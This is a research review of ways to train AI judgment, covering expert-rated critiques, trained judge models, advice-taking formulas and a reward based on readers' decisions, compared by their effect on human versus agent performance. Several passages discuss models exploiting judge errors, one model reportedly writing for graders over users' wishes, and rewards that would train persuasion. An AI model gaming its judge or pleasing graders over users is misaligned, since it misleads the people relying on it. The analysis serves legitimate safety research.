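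One experiment could measure both effects. Researchers would start with two copies of a current model, train one on resolved events and give the other the same amount of training with coin-flip rewards. They would then collect decisions in which every option has a known result. One example is choosing which of three school programs to fund, after a randomized trial has tested all three but before the results are published. Each copy would make the choices alone, and education officials would make the same choices after reading forecasts from one of the copies, assigned at random. The difference between the two groups of officials gives U₁ − U₀, the difference between the two copies gives S₁ − S₀, and subtracting one from the other gives D. A third group of officials, given no forecasts, would show whether either copy helps at all, although its results cancel out of D.

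The human part would be expensive. If officials choose the best program about 60% of the time, detecting a three-percentage-point improvement by the usual statistical standards takes about 4,200 decisions per group, or 210 officials in each group making 20 decisions each. The study would actually need more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The choices would also have to come from many different trials, since a forecaster that happens to be right about one school program may be wrong about the next. Also running both copies on ordinary agent tasks would cost far less and would test whether the gain extends to work that involves no explicit forecast.

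## Training judgment where no outcome can be checked

A school program eventually produces results that someone can measure, but much of a merger memo does not. For example, nobody will ever observe whether its argument about the competitor's management was good. To reward such work, developers have to use an opinion of the work itself instead of an outcome. They can ask experts to rate answers, write a list of the criteria experts look for (a rubric), or train a judge model to predict the experts' ratings.

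### From an expert's rating to a reward

In Cooper and colleagues' dataset of critiques, one position is that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, is good because it lets voters be honest instead of strategic. According to one critique, someone who likes two candidates almost equally still has to be strategic, because if she fears that the second will beat the first, she should vote only for the first. Four experts rated the strength of this critique from 0.55 to 0.94 out of 1, but their overall ratings all fell between 0.27 and 0.35. The expert who found the objection strongest also thought it was a side issue, so the differences largely cancelled out. Cooper and colleagues rely on this kind of agreement in overall ratings.

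Their rubric defines seven scales. Besides strength and the overall rating, these cover centrality (how much the position depends on the point under attack), correctness, clarity, dead weight (material that isn't part of the criticism) and whether the critique keeps to a single issue. Researchers can test a model by asking it for the same seven numbers. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the formula for the model's error when the expert found the critique reasonably clear:

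0.5·|Δ overall| + 0.2·|Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1·|Δ clarity| + 0.1·|Δ correctness| + 0.05·|Δ dead weight| + 0.05·|Δ single issue|

where Δ is the difference between the model's number and the expert's. Claude Opus 4 gave the weak critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0.9 overall, 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. Emery Cooper gave it 0 on all three, and the two agreed on everything else. The error is therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73, about three times the model's average of 0.24.

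An expert needs 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. A reinforcement learning run might use 10,000 questions with sixteen answers to each, and at ten minutes an answer, rating them all would take one person about 13 years of full-time work. Developers can use the experts' time to build a judge instead:

1. Experts rate several hundred answers according to the rubric.
2. Developers train a model to reproduce those ratings and test it on rated answers that they held back.
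3. The model they want to improve writes several answers to a new question, and the judge scores each one.
4. The training procedure uses the scores as rewards, just as it would use test results.

Developers build ordinary reward models from readers' preferences. But an expert with a rubric has to assess correctness separately from clarity, so a fluent but mistaken memo is less likely to get a high rating.

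### A judge trained on a few hundred critiques

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a 2026 project that carried out the first two steps with this dataset, called LMCA. The team fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on about 340 rated critiques at a time.

After reading a position and a critique, the judge computes a probability for each digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. Its rating is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. If it puts 50% on 6, 30% on 7 and 20% on 8, the rating is 6.7. This method takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It also suits the data, because the experts left few written explanations that a model could learn to imitate. During training, the target was a bell curve around the expert's rating, so a near miss got a smaller penalty than a large error. Training on the average alone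 would have let the model match a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.

The team then measured how well the judge ranked critiques of the same position. Only pairs ranked in the wrong order add to the error, each by the difference between the expert's two ratings. Training reduced the error on the test critiques in all five of the ways the team split the data into training and test sets. Training closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, which could reason at length before it gave a rating. These runs made only three passes through the training data. On one split, three passes reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.076, and a run of twelve passes reduced it to 0.053.

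Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one test set, the untrained model gave scores of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless, and to 10% of equally bad human-written ones. After training, it scored none of them that high.

A judge could achieve this improvement by learning to recognise a machine's writing style, since the model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak. The team so also tested the judge on reworded critiques, and the improvement remained. The results were less consistent on Mandarin translations, where the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits, although the longer run improved these results too. Some superficial cues may survive rewording, so these tests can't show that the judge follows the arguments.

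A few hundred ratings are unlikely to teach a model philosophy. The team thinks the model already had much of the ability and that training drew it out. If so, anyone who can pay for some expert ratings, including companies that build agents, will be able to train this kind of judge cheaply.

General progress also seems to be improving judges. Cooper and colleagues found that extra reasoning hardly changed how well models from 2025 rated critiques. They guessed that reasoning skills learned on mathematics and code didn't carry over to philosophy. But in a small test for the 2026 project, reasoning reduced Opus 4.8's ranking error from 0.065 to 0.050.

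Nobody appears to have published the remaining steps, which use the judge's scores to train another model. The team calls this a natural next step and expects the trained model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* used LMCA only to compare models before and after a different kind of training.

### Choosing between research proposals

A company's board mostly chooses between projects, which is different from finding faults in an argument. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. A proposal has no score until someone judges it, whereas the models Jaffe and Sherburn tested could normally see a score after each experiment.

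Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 infer a question that might have led to each of 93 proposals by human researchers, then write new proposals to answer such questions. Other copies of the model filtered out the weaker proposals, leaving 135 for 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored these from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

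Before discussing two proposals, researchers agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 23%, the two had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgments in which researchers reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only these judgments, and only when the two scores were at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal had appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

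They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The figure is 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with 60% of the labels.

That 60% could easily be luck. If 19 people tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs, the luckiest would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned as long as possible, which is some evidence of real skill. But no other model improved with longer reasoning both when it compared two proposals and when it scored them one at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models on general tests of agents, scored near chance.

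One reason for the low scores is that models give too much credit to proposals that answer the question directly, despite an instruction in the rubric not to focus on this. Directness seemed to drive 42% of the models' explanations when both proposals addressed the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 agreed with 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs with different questions. If the same runs produced both figures, it agreed with only about a quarter of the labels on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

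Skill at one kind of judgment also doesn't guarantee skill at another. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines an enlarged LMCA with tests of consistency and decision theory. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 against an estimated maximum of about 91, but it scored near chance on TASTE. A judge that rates philosophical critiques well may therefore be of little use for ranking research projects or mergers.

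### One judge for advice and for plans

A judge that can score a memo recommending an acquisition can also score an agent's plan for carrying one out. To train the agent, a developer would replace the memo writer with the agent in step 3 and keep the other steps the same. The agent could also use the judge without further training, by drafting sixteen plans and carrying out the highest-scoring one.

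The proposals in TASTE could serve either purpose, since a supervisor could read them before deciding what to fund, or the model that wrote them could go on to run the experiments. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark to track progress toward automating safety research, and they suggest that models able to predict experts' opinions could replace researchers' feedback. A model that predicted those opinions well would be the verifier that Kirgis and colleagues thought could drive quick progress in research agents.

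Cooper and colleagues, who developed LMCA, want AI to help people reason about conceptual questions, but they hope for more than advice. They write that much depends on how early people can "automate or uplift" work that reduces the risks from AI, relative to when dangerous capabilities arrive. For that purpose, it matters less whether the work is done by agents or by people with better tools.

Cooper and colleagues also score new arguments without training a separate judge. One model writes a new critique of a position from the dataset, and a second model rates it using the rubric and the existing critiques with their expert ratings. They call the results fairly accurate. They use this method to measure how well models argue, but a developer could use the same ratings as a reward. Developers have already tried rubric rewards on tasks without automatic checks. Baig and colleagues cite *Rubrics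 as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) as an example.

Even a mediocre judge could help an agent more than it helps an expert. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two plans with no idea which is better, so it picks correctly half the time. A judge that is right 60% of the time would raise the agent's success rate by 10 points. Experts who are right 77% of the time would gain nothing from this judge unless they could tell which of their own choices were doubtful, and they would do worse if they always deferred to it. If the experts gain nothing, solo performance rises by 10 points and human uplift is 0, so D is −10. A board that knew as little as the agent could also gain 10 points by following the judge, and D would then be 0.

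Some parts of a rubric favor human augmentation, though. Clarity and concision matter to someone who has to read a memo, while an agent's plan can succeed even if it is badly written.

### Shared mistakes and exploited judges

Experts can agree because they share a mistake. If two researchers each identify the better of two proposals with probability a, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

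a² + (1 − a)²

When a is 0.8, they agree 68% of the time. If both wrongly believe that a certain technique will work on future models, and therefore choose the worse proposal in 30% of the pairs, they will agree more often, about 78% of the time, but each will be right only 56% of the time. A judge trained on their labels would learn the false belief too. Keeping only the pairs on which they agree would not help, because it would keep all of these shared mistakes.

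Both datasets depend on a few people. A judge trained on LMCA mostly learns to predict the opinions of Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all of the arguments. Four to six people also rated about 50 arguments independently and then discussed them for seven to eight hours in total. Experts disagree somewhat, so even the best possible judge would not match their ratings perfectly. According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, and the team puts its practical maximum at about 85. In *TASTE*, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and a commenter doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

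Instead of relying on expert opinion, developers could wait to see how other researchers respond to a piece of work. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would gather citations and found that leading models were bad at it. It also suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure of quality. A paper may be cited often because its topic is fashionable.

A judge that is accurate enough to compare models may still work poorly as a reward, because a model trained against it tends to learn to exploit its errors. Suppose one memo in a thousand contains a trick, such as an impressive but irrelevant statistic, that earns full marks for a worthless argument. A company that picks the best of sixteen memos has a 1.6% chance of encountering the trick. A training run that produces 10,000 memos will almost certainly encounter it, and each reward makes it more common. An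 ordinary test can miss an error this rare. The trained conceptual reasoning judge gave none of the 58 bad model-written critiques a high score, but this is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%.

Forethought's concern about explanations that merely feel satisfying applies to experts too, since they also judge arguments without knowing the truth. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when its user wanted something else. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model.

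Using AI systems to judge other AI systems also creates what Forethought calls a regress problem. An error in the first judge can pass to the models it trains, and those models may help train later judges. Developers would need a reason to expect these errors to shrink rather than grow. TASTE may offer an early warning, because copies of Opus 4.6 selected the proposals before people saw them. The models may have had trouble ranking the selected proposals partly because an AI grader had approved them all. Training has the same effect, since a model learns to write whatever its judge rates highly.

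Cooper and colleagues' index includes a test of whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, which requires neither an outcome nor an expert. For example, a model that gives a merger a 60% chance of success shouldn't give a 70% chance that the merger succeeds and the engineers stay, because the second outcome requires the merger to succeed. A computer can check this instantly, so developers could use it as a reward. But a model that was certain every merger would succeed could also pass every time.

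## How much better machine judgment improves human decisions

Resolved events, expert ratings and trained judges can all improve a model's own judgment. How much a board gains from that depends on how often it accepts good advice and rejects bad advice.

### A formula for taking advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, describe advice-taking with signal detection theory, which measures how well someone separates real signals from false ones. In their model, a person chooses between two options, sees which one the AI system recommends, and then either keeps the first choice or switches. Four numbers determine the result:

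- H, the person's accuracy alone
- A, the AI system's accuracy alone
- h, how often a person who is wrong switches to correct advice
- f, how often a person who is right switches to wrong advice

There are three ways for the person to end up right. Both may be right from the start, which has probability HA. The person may be right and ignore wrong advice, with probability H(1 − A)(1 − f). Or the person may be wrong and accept correct advice, with probability (1 − H)Ah. The accuracy of the person and the AI together is the sum:

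T = HA + H(1 − A)(1 − f) + (1 − H)Ah

Collecting the terms that contain A gives

T = H(1 − f) + A · [Hf + (1 − H)h]

so each extra point of AI accuracy adds Hf + (1 − H)h points to the person's final accuracy. The part (1 − H)h comes from mistakes that the person now corrects. The part Hf comes from correct decisions that bad advice would have spoiled.

Suppose a board alone judges 70% of mergers correctly and its AI adviser judges 80% correctly. When the board is wrong, it accepts correct advice 60% of the time, and when it is right, it accepts wrong advice 30% of the time. With the adviser, the board is right 80.2% of the time. If training raises the adviser's accuracy to 90%, the board's rises to 84.1%. The board gains 3.9 points from a 10-point improvement in the adviser, so D, the differential effect, is −6.1.

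Training might instead change only how the adviser presents its advice, leaving its accuracy at 80%. If the board then accepts correct advice 80% of the time, up from 60%, the board's accuracy rises by 4.8 points, to 85%. The adviser is no more accurate alone, so D is +4.8.

A board could get the full benefit of a more accurate adviser by following every recommendation, but then the AI system would in effect be making the decisions. A board that accepted all correct advice and rejected all wrong advice would already be right 94% of the time with an adviser that is 80% accurate. Raising the adviser's accuracy by ten points would raise the board's by only three, because the board needs help with only 30% of mergers. A small gain from a better model therefore does not always mean that people use advice badly.

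In the original example, the board and its adviser do slightly better together than either does alone. Once the adviser's accuracy passes 80.3%, the adviser alone does better than the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in real experiments with generative AI. Their system uses AI agents to find and combine published studies, and its latest run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

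People also gained more from AI on tasks where the AI alone outperformed them, as the formula predicts. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

### What people do with advice

The board's rates of 60% and 30% are invented. Berger and colleagues estimated real ones from ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI systems were right 77% of the time on average. People accepted correct advice that contradicted their own judgment in only 34% of cases, and rejected wrong advice that contradicted their correct judgment in 80% of cases.

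The study's figures imply that people alone were right about 69% of the time. At these rates, raising AI accuracy by ten points would raise human accuracy by only about 2.4 points.

People could accept too little advice because they are stubborn or because they can't tell good advice from bad. Signal detection theory separates the two. The ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. If people accept correct and wrong advice equally often, d′ is zero. For rates of 34% and 20% it is about 0.43, which is low. People in these studies had both problems, since they mostly kept their first answer and were only slightly more willing to change it when the advice was right.

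Training that raises h by making the memo more persuasive would also raise f, because the board would accept more advice of both kinds. In the example, raising h from 0.6 to 0.8 gains 4.8 points if f stays at 0.3, but only 2 points if f rises to 0.5, and nothing if f reaches about 0.64. To get the full benefit, training has to make correct advice more convincing without doing the same for wrong advice.

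Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by not giving advice. A person and the AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing advice. When applied to the unaided judgments recorded in the same ten datasets, this method was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten. The improvement ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and was 4.45 points overall.

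The AI was right and the first person wrong in about 21% of cases. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of these, while people who received advice switched in only 34%. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person rejected the AI's answer in 47% of cases, compared with 80% for people who received advice. But these cases were less common, at 13%, so the method gained more correct decisions than it lost.

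The method needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Part of the improvement may come from that extra person, since the comparison was with a single person who received advice. The method also fails when people have little skill at the task. People were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, and they sometimes did better with advice from an AI that was right 87% of the time than with this method.

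Under the formula's assumptions, each additional point of AI accuracy with this method adds 2H(1 − H) points to the accuracy of the final decision. For a board that is right 70% of the time, that is 0.42 points. Independent judgment does not depend on persuading anyone, but the final decision still gains at most half of any improvement in the AI's accuracy.

### When advice changes how people decide

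The formula assumes that h and f stay the same when the AI improves. A board that knows its AI adviser has become more accurate would probably trust it more. If h rose from 0.6 to 0.7 and f from 0.3 to 0.4 while the adviser improved from 80% to 90%, the board would gain 5.9 points instead of 3.9.

Trust is only one influence on these rates. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Thinking Pays Off* that working out an answer takes effort and accepting advice takes almost none. Suppose avoiding that effort is worth one penny to a worker, and a right answer is worth ten pence more than a wrong one. A worker who would be right 75% of the time alone then does better by accepting advice from any AI that is right more than 65% of the time. If the AI is right less than 75% of the time, this worker relies on it too much, but for a sensible reason.

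To test whether pay could change this, the researchers gave 180 people distorted images to classify with the same AI system. With ordinary pay for correct answers, people accepted the AI's answer without trying the task in 50.5% of cases. Another group could earn a bonus for solving an image themselves, but only when the AI was unsure. This group accepted the AI's answer without trying in 19.9% of cases, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 65.3% compared with 64.3%. On images chosen because people tended to outperform the AI, accuracy was about 7.5 points higher with the bonus.

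When people were offered a bonus for solving any image, they often chose to solve it but then gave the AI's answer to collect the bonus, and accuracy fell to 63.2%. The overall differences are small, and everyone had only five minutes for 30 images. Still, reliance fell by more than half with no change in the model, so it is hard to predict from the model alone how much a new training signal would help people.

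### Evidence that people already have

The formula also assumes that people and AI make unrelated errors. If that were true, they would have disagreed in about 40% of the cases Berger and colleagues studied. They disagreed in about 33%, so their mistakes overlapped somewhat.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI system that each have several pieces of evidence, some of which they share. People who don't notice the overlap count the shared evidence twice, so when the overlap is large, a more capable AI can make them less accurate.

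Suppose a board has weighed nine equally informative facts about each merger and is right 70% of the time. An AI system that knows one of those facts is right 57% of the time on its own. If the board treats the system's advice as new evidence, the board's accuracy falls to 69.3%. A better system that knows three of the facts is right 62% of the time on its own, but treating its advice as new evidence lowers the board's accuracy further, to 69.0%.

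Now suppose the system knows three facts that the board has not considered. The system alone is still right 62% of the time, but the board's accuracy rises to about 73%. Training that moved a system from the shared facts to the new ones would therefore raise the board's accuracy by four points without improving the system's own accuracy. Kong and colleagues suggest training AI systems to supply what people lack for this reason. Their suggestion fits the merger memo, because the directors already know their own company well and may know little about the competitor's contracts.

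They also applied their model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older AI models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave it only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. GPT-4o would have done better alone than with its users. In a simulation where people trusted GPT-4o the right amount, their accuracy rose by another 2.6 points. Correcting people's trust in Llama-3.1-8b made almost no difference, because there was less to gain from its advice.

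Seeing a machine's advice can make people's errors more like the machine's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the questions a model got wrong, groups of three raters answered 36.7% correctly without help but only 20.6% when they saw the model's suggested answers.

### Agreeing with people or complementing them

If people gain most from advice that differs from what they already think, developers could train an adviser mainly on the cases people find hard. But an adviser that often contradicts people when they feel sure may lose their trust, and they may then ignore it when they need it.

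Amin, Yin and Khanna study this trade-off in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026). They assume that people always follow their own judgment when confident and, when unsure, accept the AI's answer with probability r, the share of confident cases in which the AI agrees with them.

Under this assumption, a more accurate adviser can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a board feels confident about 60 of 100 mergers and judges 48 of them correctly. It judges 20 of the other 40 correctly, where an adviser would get 28 right. One adviser contradicts the board on six of the confident cases and is right each time, so r is 0.9. With this adviser, the board makes about 75 good decisions, while the adviser alone would make 82.

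A better adviser catches all 12 of the board's confident mistakes and wrongly contradicts the board three times. The adviser would make 85 good decisions alone, but r falls to 0.75. When the board is confident, it ignores the adviser's corrections, and it consults the adviser less in the other cases, so the board makes only 74 good decisions.

Amin and colleagues trained several image classifiers on everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. People alone were right 65.1% of the time. The "aligned" classifier learned to agree with people when they were confident, and the "complementary" one focused on images that made people unsure. A "behavior-aware" classifier learned to maximise the accuracy of the person and AI together, using the reliance rule above. An ensemble used whichever of the aligned and complementary classifiers was more confident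 about each image.

The table shows their results. The last column gives D, rounded to a whole number, with the standard classifier as the alternative.

| Classifier | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with a person | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% | – |
| Aligned | 61.7% | 60.7% | 0 |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% | +10 |
| Behavior-aware | 65.0% | 70.9% | +7 |
| Ensemble | 82.6% | 75.1% | −7 |

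The behavior-aware classifier is the clearest example of a training signal that favors people. Working alone, it was almost five points worse than the standard classifier, but it was nearly two points better when working with a person. The complementary classifier has an even higher D, but almost entirely because it was worse alone, and people gained less than one point. The ensemble helped people most, but its performance alone improved by twice as much. The ensemble is therefore the best choice for improving human decisions, though someone mainly worried about agents improving more than people might prefer the behavior-aware classifier.

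These figures come from a simulation. Amin and colleagues based the simulated people's mistakes and confidence on real data, but they assumed the reliance rule, and much of the trade-off follows directly from it. They also stopped training the classifiers early so that people could still contribute. An experiment with real decision-makers would be needed to establish whether disagreement reduces their trust in an adviser this much.

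### A reward for the reader's decision

All of this suggests rewarding a model for what people decide after reading its output. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with a method they call HD-RL and tested the result on real people.

The task was to judge whether a person or an AI model wrote a short social media post. The researchers collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release, then had GPT-5.4 summarise each one and write a new post of the same length from the summary. A reader saw one post with two to six hints, such as a suggestion to look for run-on sentences. The hints never included a verdict, because the researchers wanted readers to examine the post themselves instead of adopting the model's conclusion.

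Three leading models wrote hints for 2,712 of these posts, and 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with the hints. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts and 41.2% of the AI ones. When the researchers gave the same posts and hints to Qwen 3.6, it was right 76.4% of the time, so the volunteers did poorly even though a language model could do the task.

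The results were poor partly because the hints were often misleading. Many drew attention to emotional or informal language even when an AI had written the post, which made it seem human. Volunteers judged AI posts correctly 65.3% of the time when the hints used words such as "polished" or "balanced", but only 37.3% of the time when the hints emphasised human-looking features.

Shu and colleagues then trained a human response model, which predicts what people will decide after reading a piece of advice. Qwen 3.6 converted each post and its hints into a list of numbers, and five small neural networks were trained to predict from these how likely a reader was to answer "AI". On new posts, their combined prediction matched individual readers' decisions 71.0% of the time. Shu and colleagues estimated that no model could exceed about 72.9%, because people who saw the same post and hints often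 disagreed. This estimate is rough because only about four people saw each combination. When given the posts without the hints, the networks matched only 60.8% of decisions, so they had learned something about the effect of the hints as well as the difficulty of the posts.

Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.6 to write better hints:

1. The model read a new post and wrote eight sets of hints.
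2. The response model estimated, for each set, the probability q that a reader would give the correct answer.
3. Each set received a reward of 1 + log q, with a minimum of −5.
4. The usual training procedure followed, with small penalties for length and for moving too far from the original model.

Because the reward is logarithmic, misleading hints lower it especially sharply. Raising a reader's chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 to the reward, but raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.12.

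The researchers tested the hints on 693 new participants, who made 7,455 decisions about 678 new posts. Each participant saw hints from one of four versions of Qwen 3.6, chosen at random. The first version had learned from human decisions through HD-RL. The second had learned by the same method, but from the decisions of a language model playing the part of a reader. The third had learned from an AI judge's preferences between sets of hints. The fourth had learned from an ordinary verifiable reward, which it earned by writing hints and then correctly classifying the post itself.

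| Training signal | Readers' accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted human decisions (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 60.4% to 66.8% |
| Predicted decisions of a simulated reader | 55.1% | 50.9% to 59.2% |
| Verifiable reward | 54.6% | not stated |
| AI judge's preferences | 51.0% | 47.5% to 54.5% |

These figures are adjusted for differences between posts and between participants. HD-RL's hints led by more than eight points and helped most with AI posts, where unadjusted accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 45.7% to 49.1% for the others.

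The model trained with the verifiable reward was right 85.7% of the time on its own, but people who read its hints did only slightly better than chance. For one AI-written post, supposedly by a student struggling to design a computer processor, this model's hints mentioned "emotional vulnerability" and conversational filler, which suggest a human writer, while HD-RL's hints mentioned "carefully balanced disclaimers" and smooth sentences.

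### How far the result goes

The other versions are good controls for the source of the reward because they had the same starting model and wrote hints in the same format. Extra training alone therefore cannot explain HD-RL's lead. The comparison with the simulated reader shows that human decisions contained information missing from a language model's imitation of them, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid the expense of human participants.

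But no group in the experiment judged the posts without hints or with hints from the untrained Qwen 3.6. The experiment therefore shows that HD-RL beat the other training methods, but not exactly how much the hints improved on unaided judgment. The 51.3% from the first stage is only a rough guide, since it comes from an earlier group of volunteers who read hints by other models.

The groups were also uneven, with 230 participants for HD-RL and 119 for the verifiable reward. Chance would almost never produce such a gap if everyone were equally likely to join each group. The odds may have differed by design. But if many people left before being counted, and those who left were less careful or less skilled, some of the difference in accuracy could be due to who stayed.

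Shu and colleagues do not report how well the HD-RL model detects AI writing by itself, so D cannot be calculated for this training signal. The model's solo performance may well have improved, because it has to work out who wrote a post in order to write hints that suggest an AI author only when there is one. If developers would otherwise have used the verifiable reward, switching to HD-RL would raise readers' accuracy by 9.1 points. D would then be positive unless the HD-RL model's own accuracy were at least 94.8%, 9.1 points above the 85.7% of the model trained with the verifiable reward. A differential effect is therefore likely in this comparison, though testing the HD-RL model by itself would be an easy way to check.

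It is less clear what the readers learned. A phrase like "carefully balanced" implies a verdict, and participants may have just noticed which answer the hints favored. If so, HD-RL mainly taught the model to communicate its conclusion. Telling people the conclusion outright might have worked better, since someone who always followed a detector with 85.7% accuracy would far outperform HD-RL's readers. The rates Berger and colleagues found suggest that many people would not follow it, but testing this would require another group in the experiment.

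HD-RL changes whose decision earns the reward, but it still needs the correct answer to every training question. There is no such answer for the merger memo, and no company could collect 21,263 board decisions about similar deals. Developers could start with quicker decisions that have known answers, such as forecasts of past events, and test whether the skill carries over. They would also have to guard against misuse, because rewarding a preselected answer instead of the correct one would train the model to persuade.

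### Helping another model

Testing advice on people is slow, so some researchers use a weaker model as a substitute. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models do work themselves with how well they help another model do it, using seven tasks based on real jobs. The model being tested either produces the finished work (automation) or writes guidance for a less capable model that then produces it (assistance). A panel of language models compares the results in pairs, using a rubric for each task and without knowing which model was responsible. The researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times.

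The two rankings were only modestly correlated. On five of the seven tasks, the model that was best at automation was not the best assistant. On three tasks, the worker did better alone than with guidance from any model, and on average only one model's guidance was better than none.

This supports the view that a model's skill at a task can differ from its skill at helping with it, as it did for the model with the verifiable reward in the HD-RL experiment. It also suggests that a reward for assistance could teach something that ordinary rewards don't. But no people did or judged the work in CentaurBench. A weaker model may fail to use guidance that would help an accountant, or benefit from detailed instructions that an accountant would find useless. In the HD-RL experiment, hints optimised for a simulated reader helped real readers much less.

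The choice of a weaker model also affects who would benefit from such a reward. An agent in charge of an acquisition might ask one cheaper model to review contracts and another to check the accounts, and clear guidance would make them all more useful. TasteVal already used one model to plan experiments and another to carry them out. A team of models with no person in it counts as an AI system working alone, so training a model on CentaurBench's assistance score would directly improve solo performance. It might also help people, but the benchmark cannot measure that.

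Repeating the same seven tasks with human workers in place of the weaker model would show whether the assistants that help models most also help people most. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) calls for benchmarks that measure AI's value to people. If assistants ranked similarly with models and with people, developers could use model workers as a cheap substitute for human participants, but any reward based on model workers would also help teams of agents.

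## What a training signal that favors people would need

Of the training signals tried so far, HD-RL comes closest to helping people more than agents. In that experiment, Shu and colleagues rewarded hints according to the decisions that readers were likely to make. Its success and the weaknesses of the other signals suggest five requirements:

1. The reward depends on a person's decision, not on the model's own answer.
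2. The gain shrinks when no person takes part.
3. Developers cannot cheaply turn the signal into a reward for acting.
4. The reward follows the truth, not approval.
5. Developers would not supply the signal anyway.

These requirements correspond to the parts of D = (U₁ − U₀) − (S₁ − S₀). Rewarding correct human decisions raises U₁, the uplift in the world with the signal. S₁ stays close to S₀ if the gain depends on a person and agents can't easily use the signal. D is zero if developers would have supplied the signal anyway.

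### The reasons for each requirement

A verifiable reward depends on whether the model's answer is correct, while a reward for human decisions depends on whether the reader's answer is. With the latter, a model gets no reward for an accurate memo that the board misreads or ignores. In the HD-RL experiment, training with the reward for human decisions made readers about nine points more accurate than training with the verifiable reward did.

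But a model could earn such a reward by printing "buy" or "don't buy" at the top of every memo. If the board always followed that advice, its accuracy would equal the model's, agents would benefit just as much from every improvement, and D would be zero. The signal therefore has to improve something that matters mainly to a human decision-maker, such as an explanation or a fact that the directors lack. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains a language model to find information that adds to judgments people already have, so repeating what the board knows would earn little reward. But an agent with access to the company's files could use many of the same facts. The gain depends on a person only to the extent that the person knows something the agent doesn't or needs help the agent doesn't.

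A reward for advising people can be very easy to reuse for agents, because a developer can replace the human reader with a model. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models that advise other language models. On a test of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone, 52.0% with an untrained adviser and 76.8% with a trained one. Another trained adviser helped a coding agent take fewer steps without solving fewer problems. Data on how people respond to advice is harder to reuse for agents, because people and models make different mistakes.

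Approval is a poor substitute for truth, even when it is sincere. Shu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people gave the worst ratings to the decision aid that helped them most. AI judges can also prefer misleading help. When one chose between two sets of hints about AI-written posts, it picked the set suggesting a human author in over 83% of cases. Developers can instead get the truth from resolved events, randomized trials or documents in which they have planted errors.

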